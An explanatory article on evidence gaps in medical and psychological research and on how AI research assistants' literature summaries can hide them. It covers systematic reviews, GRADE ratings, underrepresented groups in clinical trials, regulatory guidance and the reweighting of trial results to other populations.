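# AI literature synthesis and gaps in the underlying scientific evidence

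## What is an evidence gap, and how can a summary hide it?

An evidence gap is a population, or a set of conditions, for which there are too few usable results to answer a question. Conditions include a study's setting, the dose, the comparator (what the treatment was compared with), the length of follow-up and the period. Researchers examine a study population, but a reader wants to apply the result to a target population, whose members may be older, sicker or poorer, or live on another continent. If the studies contain too little about those people, the answer for them is not yet known.

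A short summary can easily leave that answer out. Many people now get their summaries from an AI research assistant, a system that searches for, reads and summarises scientific papers. It is built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Knowing how specialists do the same job by hand makes it easier to see what can go missing. Most of the examples here are medical because medicine has the most developed rules for this work.

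### How a systematic review works

In a systematic review, researchers find, select and appraise all the studies on a question by rules they set in advance. The aim is to minimise bias, according to *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), the opening chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews. The reviewers write the rules into a protocol, which makes it harder to bend them later towards a result they like.

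The question usually names a population, an intervention, a comparator and an outcome (PICO). *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes the next steps. The team searches several databases and screens every record against the inclusion criteria, often going through tens of thousands of records to find a handful of studies. It then extracts the key data from each study that qualifies. Around 15% of the items people extract contain errors, most of them minor. The team then assesses the risk of bias by asking whether a study's design could have skewed its result, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting or because many dropped out.

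If the studies are similar enough, the team runs a meta-analysis, which statistically combines their results into a pooled estimate. This is an average effect in which the more precise studies usually count for more. Statisticians call it heterogeneity when results differ between studies by more than chance would produce, and the average may then describe none of the studies well. Cumpston and colleagues write that a review often takes more than two years from protocol to completion.

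The last step is to rate how far anyone should trust the estimate. GRADE, the standard system for this, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a later chapter of the same handbook, set out the procedure. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from other designs normally starts at low, because the treated and untreated people may have differed from the outset. Reviewers then look for five problems:

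- risk of bias in the studies themselves
- inconsistency, meaning results that vary without a good explanation
- indirectness, the mismatch between what researchers studied and what the reader is asking
- imprecision, meaning too few participants or events
- publication bias, which arises when investigators leave unwelcome results unpublished

A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. The rating of observational evidence can also go up, for instance when the effect is very large. In Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a set of training slides, "low" means the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, and "very low" means it probably does.

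Of GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating, indirectness is the most relevant to evidence gaps. Schünemann and colleagues describe a review on preventing further trouble in people with coronary heart disease, where most of the trials happened to enroll people who also had diabetes. Those trials are indirect evidence about heart patients in general. Conversely, reviewers who find few or no trials in people with diabetes may use trials in people without it and lower the rating. A reviewer who uses GRADE may therefore apply a result where direct evidence is missing, but has to record doing so.

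An example table in the same chapter covers giving probiotics to children who are taking antibiotics. In seven studies with 1,474 children under five, 22.3% of those without probiotics got diarrhoea, compared with 8.9% of those with them. The risk ratio was 0.41, meaning the risk with probiotics was 41% of the risk without. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 0.29 to 0.55. In four studies with 624 children over five, the risk ratio was 0.81 and the interval was 0.53 to 1.21, from a near-halving of the risk to an increase of a fifth. The table lists the certainty of the evidence as moderate for the younger children and low for the older ones.

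If the table were not split by age, its two rows would be combined into one. Weighting them by their precision gives a risk ratio of about 0.53, with an interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.68. The claim that probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children on antibiotics would then wrongly appear secure for a ten-year-old.

### What an AI research assistant does instead

In the simplest case, a chatbot answers a question with a paragraph based on its training or a few retrieved papers. "Deep research" products run for longer and return a report with citations. In *How deep is your deep research*, the publisher Elsevier lists the stages of its own product, LeapSpace, as planning, sub-queries, retrieval, coordination and report writing. The list does not include risk-of-bias appraisal or certainty rating.

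AI systems also differ in how independently they work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes an assistant, which supports particular tasks under close human direction, from an agentic system, which plans and carries out a multi-step workflow. Most academic search products began with fixed workflows. *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search* (Tay) quotes the chief technology officer of BMJ Group, a medical publisher, who says those workflows date from a time when models were weaker.

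Deep research reports differ most from systematic reviews in who checks what. In *ARISMA*, a set of guidelines for reviews that use AI, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) divide those uses into assistive (suggesting search terms, removing duplicates), adjudicative (judging whether a study is eligible) and generative (drafting text). They ask for stricter checks as the consequences grow, and they accept generated text only as a draft based on data people have already verified. In a deep research report, the system searches, selects and drafts in one run, and the reader gets that draft.

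Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants from a summary. Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, values these tools for an overview of the literature that helps people read and think, not for a finished review. Others are more optimistic. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) covers a study in *Nature* in which experts preferred the summaries of OpenScholar, a model that academics built for literature reviews. But an expert can prefer a summary for its coverage and clarity without checking whom the underlying studies enrolled.

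### No studies, inconclusive studies, no difference

The sentence "There is no evidence that the treatment helps these patients" can mean that no studies exist, that the existing studies are inconclusive, or that good studies show no difference large enough to matter. The first two are evidence gaps, and only the third is a reason to believe that the treatment doesn't work.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is the classic statement of the problem. Altman and Bland object to calling a trial "negative" when its result is not statistically significant, because such a trial has usually shown only an absence of evidence of a difference. One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100,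 which left them a 5% chance of a significant result even if a worthwhile difference existed. They concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect can lead to avoidable deaths. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, reached statistical significance, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant individual trials for a long delay before doctors appreciated streptokinase's value.

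Researchers can find evidence that an effect is absent, but it takes work. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of metformin, a diabetes drug suspected of causing lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, because a related drug, phenformin, does. Very large observational studies found no link. Doctors alert to the condition would, if anything, have over-reported it in patients on metformin, so bias can't easily explain the finding. Schünemann and colleagues would call this moderate or even high certainty evidence against a link at normal doses.

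Even experts sometimes summarize inconclusive results as "no difference". Marson Smith, Ware and colleagues (2020), in *Claims of 'no difference' or 'no effect'*, report that 21.3% of 1,212 Cochrane abstracts from 2001 and 2002 contained such a claim without qualification. In their own survey of reviews from 2017, the share was 7.8% of 460 Cochrane abstracts and 6.0% of 218 others. They attribute part of the drop to more careful wording, but they had also made the judging stricter, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable. They also collected 71 other phrasings, including "does not affect", that most of a panel of six colleagues found unacceptable. Reviewers make the opposite error too. *Beyond statistical significance*, an analysis of 2,337 Cochrane reviews, found 139 cases in which reviewers stressed a meaningful difference despite a non-significant result. In about a quarter of these,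 they claimed a greater benefit or harm without mentioning the uncertainty.

A Cochrane review of face masks, published in January 2023, shows how a summary can hide an evidence gap. It pooled six trials of masks in the community and found a risk ratio of 1.01, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.42. The review reported that masks probably make "little or no difference", which commentators turned into "masks don't work". In Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023), the editor-in-chief of its library called that reading inaccurate and misleading, and the results inconclusive. The trials had tested the promotion of mask wearing, so they could not settle whether a mask protects someone who actually wears it. In the most heavily weighted trial, 42.3% of people encouraged to wear masks did so, against 13.3% of the others. Cochrane apologised for ambiguous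 wording in the plain-language summary and sought changes from the review's authors, then dropped the request in 2024. If a review's publisher and authors can't agree on how to word a finding, a model that compresses the review into two sentences has little to guide its wording.

Reviewers call a review "empty" when no studies meet its criteria. Moreal, Magro and colleagues (2026), in *Publication Dynamics Where Evidence Is Missing*, cite a count from searches up to 2010 in which 8.7% of Cochrane reviews were empty. One team in their survey went through 3,290 records on helping children with cancer share in decisions about their care, and included none. But an empty review doesn't prove that nobody has studied the question. Moreal and colleagues point out that the search may have missed studies, or that the criteria may have been too strict, for example by admitting only randomised trials.

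### Where a group drops out

A reader may ask an AI research assistant about a particular group of people and get a confident answer that never mentions them. Information about the group could have been lost at any of four points.

Researchers may never have studied the group in question. *School absenteeism in autistic children and adolescents* reviewed a sizable literature, most of it from the last decade, and found that it lacked studies from low-income countries. The research on how common absence is came from only a few countries, mainly the United Kingdom and the United States. Even the best search of that literature would not produce an answer for a child in Malawi.

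A gap can also arise when researchers include a group but never report its results separately. The same reviewers judged that sex and age differences had received too little study. If each paper gives one figure for all pupils, readers can't tell what the results were for girls, even if every sample included them. The researchers may well have the separate data in their files.

A tool may fail to retrieve a published result for a particular group. Elsevier's LeapSpace draws on more than 25 million full-text articles, mostly from 2000 onwards. If the only trial that reported results separately for some group dates from 1988, the system may have only a database record of it, or nothing. Search terms and language can also cause a tool to miss a result.

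Finally, the tool may retrieve the right paper but drop the qualifier. Without "under five", the probiotics result becomes "probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children on antibiotics", which is a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category. This is overgeneralization, a conclusion broader than the evidence or the summarised text supports.

A summary can leave out a group of people for four reasons. Researchers may not have studied the group, or may not have reported its results separately. These are gaps in the literature, and a tool can at best point them out. The tool may also have made an error, either by missing a relevant paper or by dropping a qualifier. The reader can't tell which of the four happened, because the summary reads the same in each case. The remedies are, in order, a new study, a new analysis of existing data, a better search, and more careful wording.

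Human reviewers also miss papers and overstate results. But a systematic review normally lists the databases its authors searched and their reasons for excluding studies, so a sceptical reader can work out why a study was left out. A chat answer rarely includes this information.

### How researchers classify gaps

Researchers have no agreed vocabulary for gaps. *Key stakeholders' perspectives and experiences with defining, identifying and displaying gaps*, the protocol for an interview study, cites a review that found 12 different definitions. The protocol itself starts by defining a gap as a topic for which missing or insufficient information limits the ability to reach a conclusion. This definition covers more than unstudied topics. *Mechanisms of manipulation*, a review of spinal manipulation, notes that a gap may be an area that researchers have studied, but not well.

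The typologies vary just as much. *Bridging, Mapping, and Addressing Research Gaps in Health Sciences* lists 14 types of gap, from knowledge gaps to rehabilitation gaps. Adu and Miles describe a scheme of six types by Müller-Bloch and Kranz, which includes contradictory evidence, the knowledge void and the clash between what people know and what they do. They trace it to a framework Robinson and colleagues published in 2011.

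The 2011 framework is the most useful for someone asking whether a result covers a given group, because it requires the reviewer to locate each gap by population, intervention, comparison, outcome and setting, and then to give the reason the evidence falls short. The four possible reasons are insufficient or imprecise information, biased information, inconsistent results (or too few to judge consistency), and not the right information. These correspond closely to GRADE's imprecision, risk of bias, inconsistency and indirectness, so a team that has already rated its evidence has done much of the work of identifying the reasons. The older children in the probiotics table fall under "insufficient or imprecise information". For a reader who wants to know what a worn mask does, the mask trials fall largely under "not the right information".

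Another way to look for gaps is an evidence gap map, a grid of populations or interventions against outcomes or settings that shows how many studies fall in each cell. According to *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)*, the map's makers choose the framework before plotting studies on it. A category left out of the framework therefore can't show up as empty.

All these schemes depend on the reviewer having found the relevant evidence. If an AI research assistant searches badly and reports "insufficient information", it records a retrieval failure as a gap in the science. People also have trouble describing gaps precisely. When Robinson and colleagues tested their framework, different users described gaps at different levels of detail. Slides on the US National Academies website report that a search of five clinical guidelines found 62 gaps. Only one had its population,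 intervention, comparison and outcome all specified, and the guideline committees had flagged only about a fifth of the 62 as research gaps.

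## Which people and conditions does research leave out?

Researchers decide whom to study long before anyone summarises the results. Meta-researchers, who study research itself, check those decisions by counting who took part in a batch of studies, most often psychology experiments or clinical trials.

### Psychology

In 2008 the American psychologist Jeffrey Arnett published the best-known count of where psychology's samples come from. He recorded the country of each sample in the leading journals of six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. The United States supplied 68% of the samples, and Western industrialised countries together supplied 96%, although they had only 12% of the world's population. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used his figures in *The weirdest people in the world?* and introduced the name WEIRD for the usual participants, who come from Western, educated, industrialised,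 rich and democratic societies. Arnett also found that 67% of the American samples in the leading journal of social psychology consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, repeated the count for 3,447 articles published in the same six journals from 2014 to 2018 and put the American share at a little over 60%. Samples from other English-speaking countries and Western Europe accounted for most of the change, and only 4–5% of samples came from the parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America where most people live. In the newest count, Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) analysed 1,217 papers published in 2024 in six leading psychology journals and found that 59% of samples were American. If the journals are comparable, the American share has fallen by about nine percentage points in nearly two decades.

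Audit results also depend on how auditors treat papers that don't say where the participants lived. Thalmayer and colleagues assumed that such a sample came from the authors' country if all the authors worked in the same one. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, counted these samples separately. Of the 1,293 samples they examined from papers published in five British journals between 2021 and 2023, 67.6% came from Western countries and 1.2% from Africa, while 13.1% had no stated country. The *British Journal of Psychology* had the lowest Western share, at 58.4%, but also the highest share with no stated country, at a quarter. When samples with no stated country are excluded, its Western share is 78%, the same as for the five journals together.

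Research coverage also varies widely among non-Western societies. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons*, an analysis of almost 1.5 million abstracts, found that when psychologists study people outside the West, they mostly choose the Confucian societies of East Asia. Pacific Island, Caribbean, Middle African and Central Asian societies are almost absent from the literature.

### Women in clinical trials

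Few diseases affect all groups equally, so auditors often assess who is included in a clinical trial with the participation-to-prevalence ratio, which is a group's share of the trial's participants divided by its share of the people who have the disease. If women are 25% of participants and 50% of patients, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means a group's share of participants matches its share of patients, and auditors commonly treat 0.8 to 1.2 as adequate.

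Rivera, Magalong and colleagues (2025), in *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023*, calculated the ratio for 1,079 trials on heart disease, stroke and related conditions such as obesity. The trials had about 1.4 million participants, 41.0% of them women. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows the median, which is the ratio of the middle trial when the trials are ordered by ratio.

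| Condition | Women among US patients | Women among all participants | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 65% | 41.7% | 0.59 |
| Coronary heart disease | 43% | 30.8% | 0.66 |
| Stroke | 57% | 35.9% | 0.74 |
| Heart failure | 45% | 37.4% | 0.80 |
| Hypertension | 49% | 50.3% | 0.82 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 57% | 27.7% | 1.30 |
| Obesity | 51% | 58.1% | 1.44 |

The row for pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, shows that women were only 27.7% of all participants, about half their share of patients, yet the median trial over-represented them. A few large trials with mostly male participants could produce this pattern, because a median counts a trial of 30 people and a trial of 3,000 equally. A meta-analysis gives more weight to large trials, so the share of all participants may be the better guide to whose data a pooled estimate reflects.

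The ratio also depends on the estimate of who has the disease. Women make up an estimated 65% of arrhythmia patients and 41.7% of trial participants, which gives a ratio of 0.64. If women were half of the patients, the same trials would have a ratio of 0.83 and count as representative. Zaaijer and Groen (2026), in *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*, warn that prevalence figures partly reflect who gets a diagnosis. If doctors tend to miss a disease in women, it will seem to have few female patients, and a trial with few women will seem representative.

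Their own audit covered pivotal trials, the late-stage studies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to decide whether to approve a drug. Of 191 groups of trial participants, 43.5% matched the sex ratio of people with the disease, 33.5% had too few women, and 23% had too many. Eight of 11 cardiovascular trials had too few women, whereas ten of 12 cancer trials matched. Psoriasis trials averaged 30.2% women, although women are about 54% of patients. Both osteoporosis trials enrolled only women, although about 18% of people with osteoporosis are men.

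Zaaijer and Groen found no trend between 2015 and 2023, but they note that nine yearly figures are too few to rule out a change. Rivera and colleagues also found no significant overall change, though heart failure trials enrolled more women over time.

### Ethnicity, age, illness and country

The same two researchers compared the race and ethnicity of trial participants with US census data. In *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs* (2025), they counted a group as sufficiently represented if its share of participants wasn't significantly below its share of the US population. Only 20 of 341 pivotal trials (6%) had enough participants from all four groups they examined (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). Among trials for drugs approved in 2023, 23% had enough Black participants and 81% had enough Asian participants.

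This test is rough because the census is a poor benchmark for any disease that is more common in some groups than in others. Small trials also pass more easily. A trial with two Black participants out of 40 passes because its shortfall from the census figure of 13.7%, though large, is not statistically significant, while a trial with 20 out of 400 has the same proportion and fails. The audit also leaves out Native American and Pacific Islander participants because trials enroll too few of them for a meaningful comparison.

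Part of the shortfall comes from where companies run their trials. In trials run entirely in the United States, an average of 17.7% of participants were Black, more than the census share. Trials with a larger share of their participants in the United States tended to have more Black and fewer Asian participants.

The trials in the cardiovascular audit were spread unevenly around the world. The United States alone hosted 676 of the 1,079 trials. Five took place only in Africa, with 464 participants in all, and two took place only in South America, with 215. Rivera and colleagues drew on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government register, which probably inflates the American share, and some of the 231 multi-region trials may have had African sites. The African trials had a median participation-to-prevalence ratio of 0.95, which is close to perfect, but a good ratio can hide an evidence gap when so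 few people took part.

Older people are also underrepresented. About a quarter of the trials had a median participant age above 65. Women's share of participants fell from 46.7% in the trials with the youngest participants to about 32% in those with a median age above 60, so older women are underrepresented by both age and sex.

Many patients have more than one long-term illness, and trial organisers often exclude them because a second illness or its treatment could make the results harder to interpret. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* cites a review of the entry criteria of 305 trials on physical illnesses. In half of the trials, the criteria excluded over 75% of people with the illness being studied.

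Some exclusions are better justified than others. *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Clinical Trials in Critical Care Medicine* covers 75 trials with 1,455 exclusion criteria, about 19 per trial. Its reviewers judged only 5.4% of the criteria poorly justified, but 60% of the trials had at least one of these. The most common was pregnancy, and others included lack of health insurance and communication barriers, such as not speaking the language.

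### Pregnancy

Pregnant women are among the groups most consistently left out of trials. *Inclusion of women who are pregnant, lactating, or of reproductive potential* (Moayad, Mihan and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 4,616 trials that companies submitted for regulatory approval between 2019 and 2023. Pregnant women took part in 1.1% of them and breastfeeding women in 0.6%. *Opening clinical trials to pregnant women*, from Clinical Trials Arena, reports a broader count in which 4% of trials on international registers over the past decade allowed pregnant women to join.

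The usual reason for excluding pregnant women from trials is to protect the fetus. Moayad and colleagues accept this when harm is known, likely or plausible, and they also accept excluding pregnant women from a trial that offers them no benefit. But in a review of 1,333 randomised trials, only 10.9% of those that excluded pregnant women explained why. Some of the excluded women would have faced very little risk. For example, one trial of a 16-week digital health programme for type 2 diabetes excluded pregnant and breastfeeding women.

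Of the 57 critical care trials that excluded pregnant people, reviewers judged that 19 had a strong justification for doing so, 19 had a possible one and 19 had a poor one.

Up to nine in ten pregnant women who have a long-term illness take some medication, and Moayad and colleagues write that the doses often come from studies of men and of women who weren't pregnant. When trials leave out pregnant women, they and their babies still face the risks in ordinary care, where nobody is systematically comparing outcomes.

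### Outside medicine

Research on the effects of climate change has a similar gap. Callaghan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, used BERT, an early language model, to find and classify a literature too large to read by hand. They estimated that about 102,000 publications document observed impacts. They then compared the locations of the studies with maps of human-caused changes in temperature and rainfall. Robust evidence of impacts that might be due to human activity was twice as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones. A poor country may therefore have fewer studies because researchers haven't looked, not because it has fewer impacts.

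### Conditions are harder to count

Researchers can compare a trial's participants with the patients who have the disease, but they have no such benchmark for doses or lengths of follow-up. This makes gaps in the conditions studied harder to measure.

Follow-up is often short because longer trials cost more and delay a drug's approval. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening. It says that safety data on 300 to 600 patients treated for six months and 100 treated for a year will usually be enough. Someone who expects to take a pill for 30 years is relying on evidence about a small part of that time.

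Trials can also compare a drug with the wrong alternative for the reader. Regulators often accept a comparison with a placebo, but if two drugs have each outperformed a placebo, a patient taking one still doesn't know whether to switch to the other.

The rules for joining a trial can also create gaps in the evidence. Later-phase trials often require women who could become pregnant to use contraception, sometimes even if they aren't sexually active. Moayad and colleagues point out that this can make it hard to tell how the drug behaves during a natural menstrual cycle. Even though these trials include women, their results may be less useful to women who don't use contraception.

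Research settings can also differ from ordinary ones. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) discusses an FDA recommendation to enroll higher-risk patients at sites with expertise in treating them. The law firm notes that this implies such patients should perhaps take the drug only at specially qualified centres. A trial can therefore include frail patients and still provide no evidence about a frail patient whose only doctor is a general practitioner. Psychology studies often take place online. Petrutiu and colleagues found that 36.6% of the samples they examined came from crowdsourcing platforms, where people do online tasks for pay. In the social psychology journal, the figure was 59%.

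### Left out, or included but invisible?

A group may be missing from the evidence because it never took part in the studies or because nobody reported its results separately, and it can be hard to tell which.

*Inclusion of under-served groups in trials*, an audit of a British primary care trials unit, found that eight of the unit's trials excluded people during pregnancy. None of the trials explicitly excluded people with learning disabilities, but none recorded whether participants had any, so later analysis can't show in which trials, if any, such people took part.

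Even when researchers record a characteristic, they often don't publish it or use it. *An Evaluation of Social Determinants of Health in Atrial Fibrillation Research* covers 240 trials, of which 32.1% reported participants' race and 12.5% included it in their statistical analysis. *Racial and Ethnic Reporting and Representation in US Alzheimer Clinical Trials* (2026) covers 71 US trials, of which 49.3% gave no data on race or ethnicity. *Racial and Ethnic Diversity in Clinical Trials for Disease Modifying Drugs* covers 37 Parkinson's disease trials. Only 19 reported race or ethnicity, and 251 of the 5,735 participants in those trials weren't White. Companies seem to do better when they report to a regulator. In the FDA data that Zaaijer and Groen used, 85% of trials had figures for all four racial and ethnic groups.

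Psychology papers in the five British journals reported participants' gender for 94.8% of samples, their education for 53%, their race for 36.7% and some indicator of socioeconomic status for 26.5%. Laws explain some of these gaps. Thalmayer and colleagues note that collecting data on ethnicity is illegal in some countries, such as France. An international standard for reporting ethnicity would therefore be hard to apply everywhere.

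Roughly two decades after approving the sleeping pill zolpidem, the FDA lowered the recommended dose for women, whose driving stayed impaired for longer than men's the next morning. Zaaijer and Groen write that this difference became evident only after researchers analysed the data separately by sex.

Unpublished results widen both kinds of gap. If a company stops a trial in pregnant women and never reports it, the published record looks the same as if the trial had never started. The audits can't correct for this because Rivera and colleagues included only completed trials with results on the register. Zaaijer and Groen included only trials behind approved drugs, which leaves out people who took part in trials of failed drugs.

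### How often do authors overgeneralise?

A narrow sample does less harm if researchers report how narrow it is. Henrich and colleagues observed that behavioural scientists routinely published claims about "humans" or "people" based only on undergraduates, often without even a cautionary footnote. They repeated Arnett's suggestion that psychologists would object if their journals' titles accurately described the people studied, for example as American psychology students.

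*Generic language in scientific communication* (DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues, 2019) examined the titles, highlights and abstracts of 1,149 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016. It found at least one generic, a claim stated without qualification, in 89% of the articles, most of which didn't mention participants' demographics in those parts. Because some findings do hold for nearly everyone, the 89% measures how often authors went beyond their evidence, not how often they were wrong.

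Researchers disagree about why papers use generics, which are unqualified claims about whole groups. Researchers may have considered whether people differ and decided that, for the question they are studying, they don't. Alternatively, short formats and competitive journals may reward bold wording. DeJesus and colleagues found more generics in the highlights than in the longer abstracts, which fits the second explanation.

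Peters, Krauss and Braganza offer a third explanation in *Generalization bias in science*. They argue that people generalise automatically, and that scientists often go beyond their samples without intending to or noticing. If so, telling authors to justify their generalisations will only partly work, because they can't justify a step they don't know they took. Peters and colleagues recommend adding strategies that counter the bias itself. Their evidence comes from findings across the cognitive sciences, so it is only indirect evidence about scientists at work. The explanations could all be partly true. An author might overgeneralise by accident in a first draft, then keep the broader claim because an editor likes it.

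These abstracts already contain many of the overgeneralisations, so an AI research assistant can report such a paper faithfully and still mislead its reader about whom the result covers.

### What funders and regulators require

In the United States, the 1993 NIH Revitalization Act requires clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and members of minority groups, with some exceptions. The rules for drug companies are less settled. In 2022 Congress required them to submit diversity action plans with enrollment goals for late-stage trials, and the FDA drafted guidance on how to do so. In early 2025, days after an executive order against diversity programs, the FDA took the draft off its website without explanation, as AJMC reported in *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials*. Decentrialz's *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026*,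 an August 2026 account from a clinical trials vendor, reports that a court order brought the draft back, the FDA missed its statutory deadline for a final version, and a different guidance document effectively replaced it.

The FDA's December 2025 guidance doesn't mention diversity, but it recommends much of what the earlier guidance did. According to King & Spalding, the FDA asks companies to enroll patients whose age, sex, race and ethnicity reflect those of the people likely to use the drug, and to avoid automatically excluding patients who are elderly, very thin or obese, or who have several illnesses. The guidance doesn't require an action plan or explain how the FDA will distinguish real differences between subgroups from chance, a problem that becomes pressing once trials include more subgroups.

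The FDA doesn't require research in pregnant women, and companies still generally leave them out of trials of new drugs. EU law allows a trial to include pregnant or breastfeeding women if it may benefit them or their child directly and the benefit outweighs the risks and burdens, and it provides some other routes to approval. Moayad and colleagues find the benefit condition odd, since the purpose of a trial is to discover whether there is a benefit.

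Regulators are working on a common approach through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared standards for drug testing and released a draft guideline, E21, in May 2025. The main change, according to Hogan Lovells' *Trial diversity in the EU*, is that companies should consider including pregnant and breastfeeding women in the testing of any medicine that people of childbearing age are likely to use. The final version isn't due until early 2028, according to *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*. Britain's medicines regulator consulted in 2025 on how to apply the international guidance, and *Experts back call to include pregnant women in clinical trials* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2026) reported that its conclusions were still pending in March 2026.

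Written guidance may not change much without pressure or money. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, already has a strategy and guidance for including under-served groups, such as pregnant people. *Do pregnant people have opportunities to participate in clinical trials?*, a 2025 survey of researchers it funds, found that only a minority of their trials include pregnant people. Most of the trials that pregnant people could join did nothing explicit to include them. Financial rewards have worked better for children. US law gives a company six more months of market exclusivity for a drug if it carries out the paediatric studies the FDA requests, and drug labels now contain far more information about children as a result. Moayad and colleagues suggest a similar reward for studies in pregnancy, after a careful assessment of its effects.

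## When can a result be applied to people who were not studied?

A conclusion can be right for people who were not studied. If a drug lowers risk by the same amount in women and men, a trial that enrolled only men gives the right answer for women too. The answer goes wrong when the size of the effect depends on a characteristic such as age (an effect modifier) and the study population has a different mix of ages from the target population. The audits of samples show where effect modifiers could make a result wrong, but not whether they do.

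### Reweighting a result

Someone who knows the effect in each group can calculate the average effect for any mix of groups:

*effect in the target population = the sum, over all groups, of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target population)*

Suppose a hypothetical treatment lowers the risk of some illness by 10 percentage points in people under 65 and by 2 points in people over 65. The trials enrolled 90% under-65s, so their average reduction is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points, which is correct for a population with that age mix. In a target population that is 60% over-65s, the average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 points.

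A health service deciding whether to pay for the treatment would want the 5.2-point average, while a 70-year-old would want the benefit at that age, which is 2 points. Working out either figure requires the effect in each age group, which a summary that gives only the 9.2-point average leaves out.

This arithmetic assumes the group effects are known exactly, but they are always estimates. Suppose they come from one trial with 1,000 participants, half of them on the treatment, and that 20% of untreated people fall ill, whatever their age. The 95% confidence interval for the trial's average would be a benefit of about 5 to 14 points. For the older target population, it would run from a harm of about 4 points to a benefit of about 15, because 60% of that estimate depends on 100 people.

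### What reweighting assumes

Researchers use the term generalizability when the trial participants belong to the target population, and transportability when they don't. *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest* gives the example of applying the results of a trial in patients diagnosed in 2005–2006 to patients diagnosed in 2021. In both cases, according to *Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers’ needs*, applying the results to the target population requires two strong assumptions beyond those the trial itself needs.

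Conditional exchangeability means that people in the trial and people in the target population would respond alike if they had the same values of the effect modifiers. In the invented example, a 70-year-old in the trial has to respond as a 70-year-old outside it would. If the trial took only 70-year-olds with healthy kidneys, and the treatment works less well in people with kidney disease, matching on age alone isn't enough to make the trial participants comparable to the target population.

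Overlap, also called positivity, means that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial. A trial with an upper age limit of 65 has no older participants to give more weight to.

Researchers often reweight individual participants so that those who resemble the target population count more. In the example, each over-65 would count six times and each under-65 a little less than half. The framework in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, which the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed, starts with a feasibility check. Before calculating anything, researchers ask whether the assumptions are plausible for the two populations and whether the effect modifiers were measured in both. Many trials would fail on measurement alone, because few record or report characteristics such as education or race.

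The overlap assumption is easier to check than exchangeability. Researchers can plot how likely each person was to take part in the trial and see whether the trial and target populations cover the same range. According to *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations*, if the trial's entry rules completely excluded some people, researchers should consider narrowing the target population to avoid extrapolating too far. Exchangeability can't be verified because it concerns how people who were never treated would have responded to treatment.

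*Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* points out that researchers can't adjust for the factor that separates two populations, such as geography or period. This problem arises in *Transporting the effect of the ASSIST school‐based smoking prevention intervention*, which applies the trial results of a school programme to prevent smoking to English pupils surveyed in 2004, 2006, 2014, 2016 and 2021. It estimates the effect on pupils' odds of weekly smoking two years after the programme. Researchers can reweight the trial's pupils to resemble the pupils of 2021 on any characteristic the trial recorded, but this can't account for e-cigarettes, which were common among teenagers by 2021 and hardly existed when the trial began. Researchers have to assume that e-cigarettes and any other unrecorded changes didn't alter the programme's effect.

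### When nobody studied the group

Suppose the trials of the invented treatment enrolled no over-65s. The effect in under-65s is still 10 points and the target population is 60% over-65s, so the overall effect in that population depends on the effect in over-65s, which is unknown. But a reviewer can assume different values for the effect in over-65s and calculate the overall effect for each.

| Assumed effect in over-65s | Resulting average in the target population |
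|---|---|
| Harm of 5 points | Benefit of 1 point |
| No effect | Benefit of 4 points |
| Benefit of 2 points | Benefit of 5.2 points |
| Benefit of 10 points | Benefit of 10 points |

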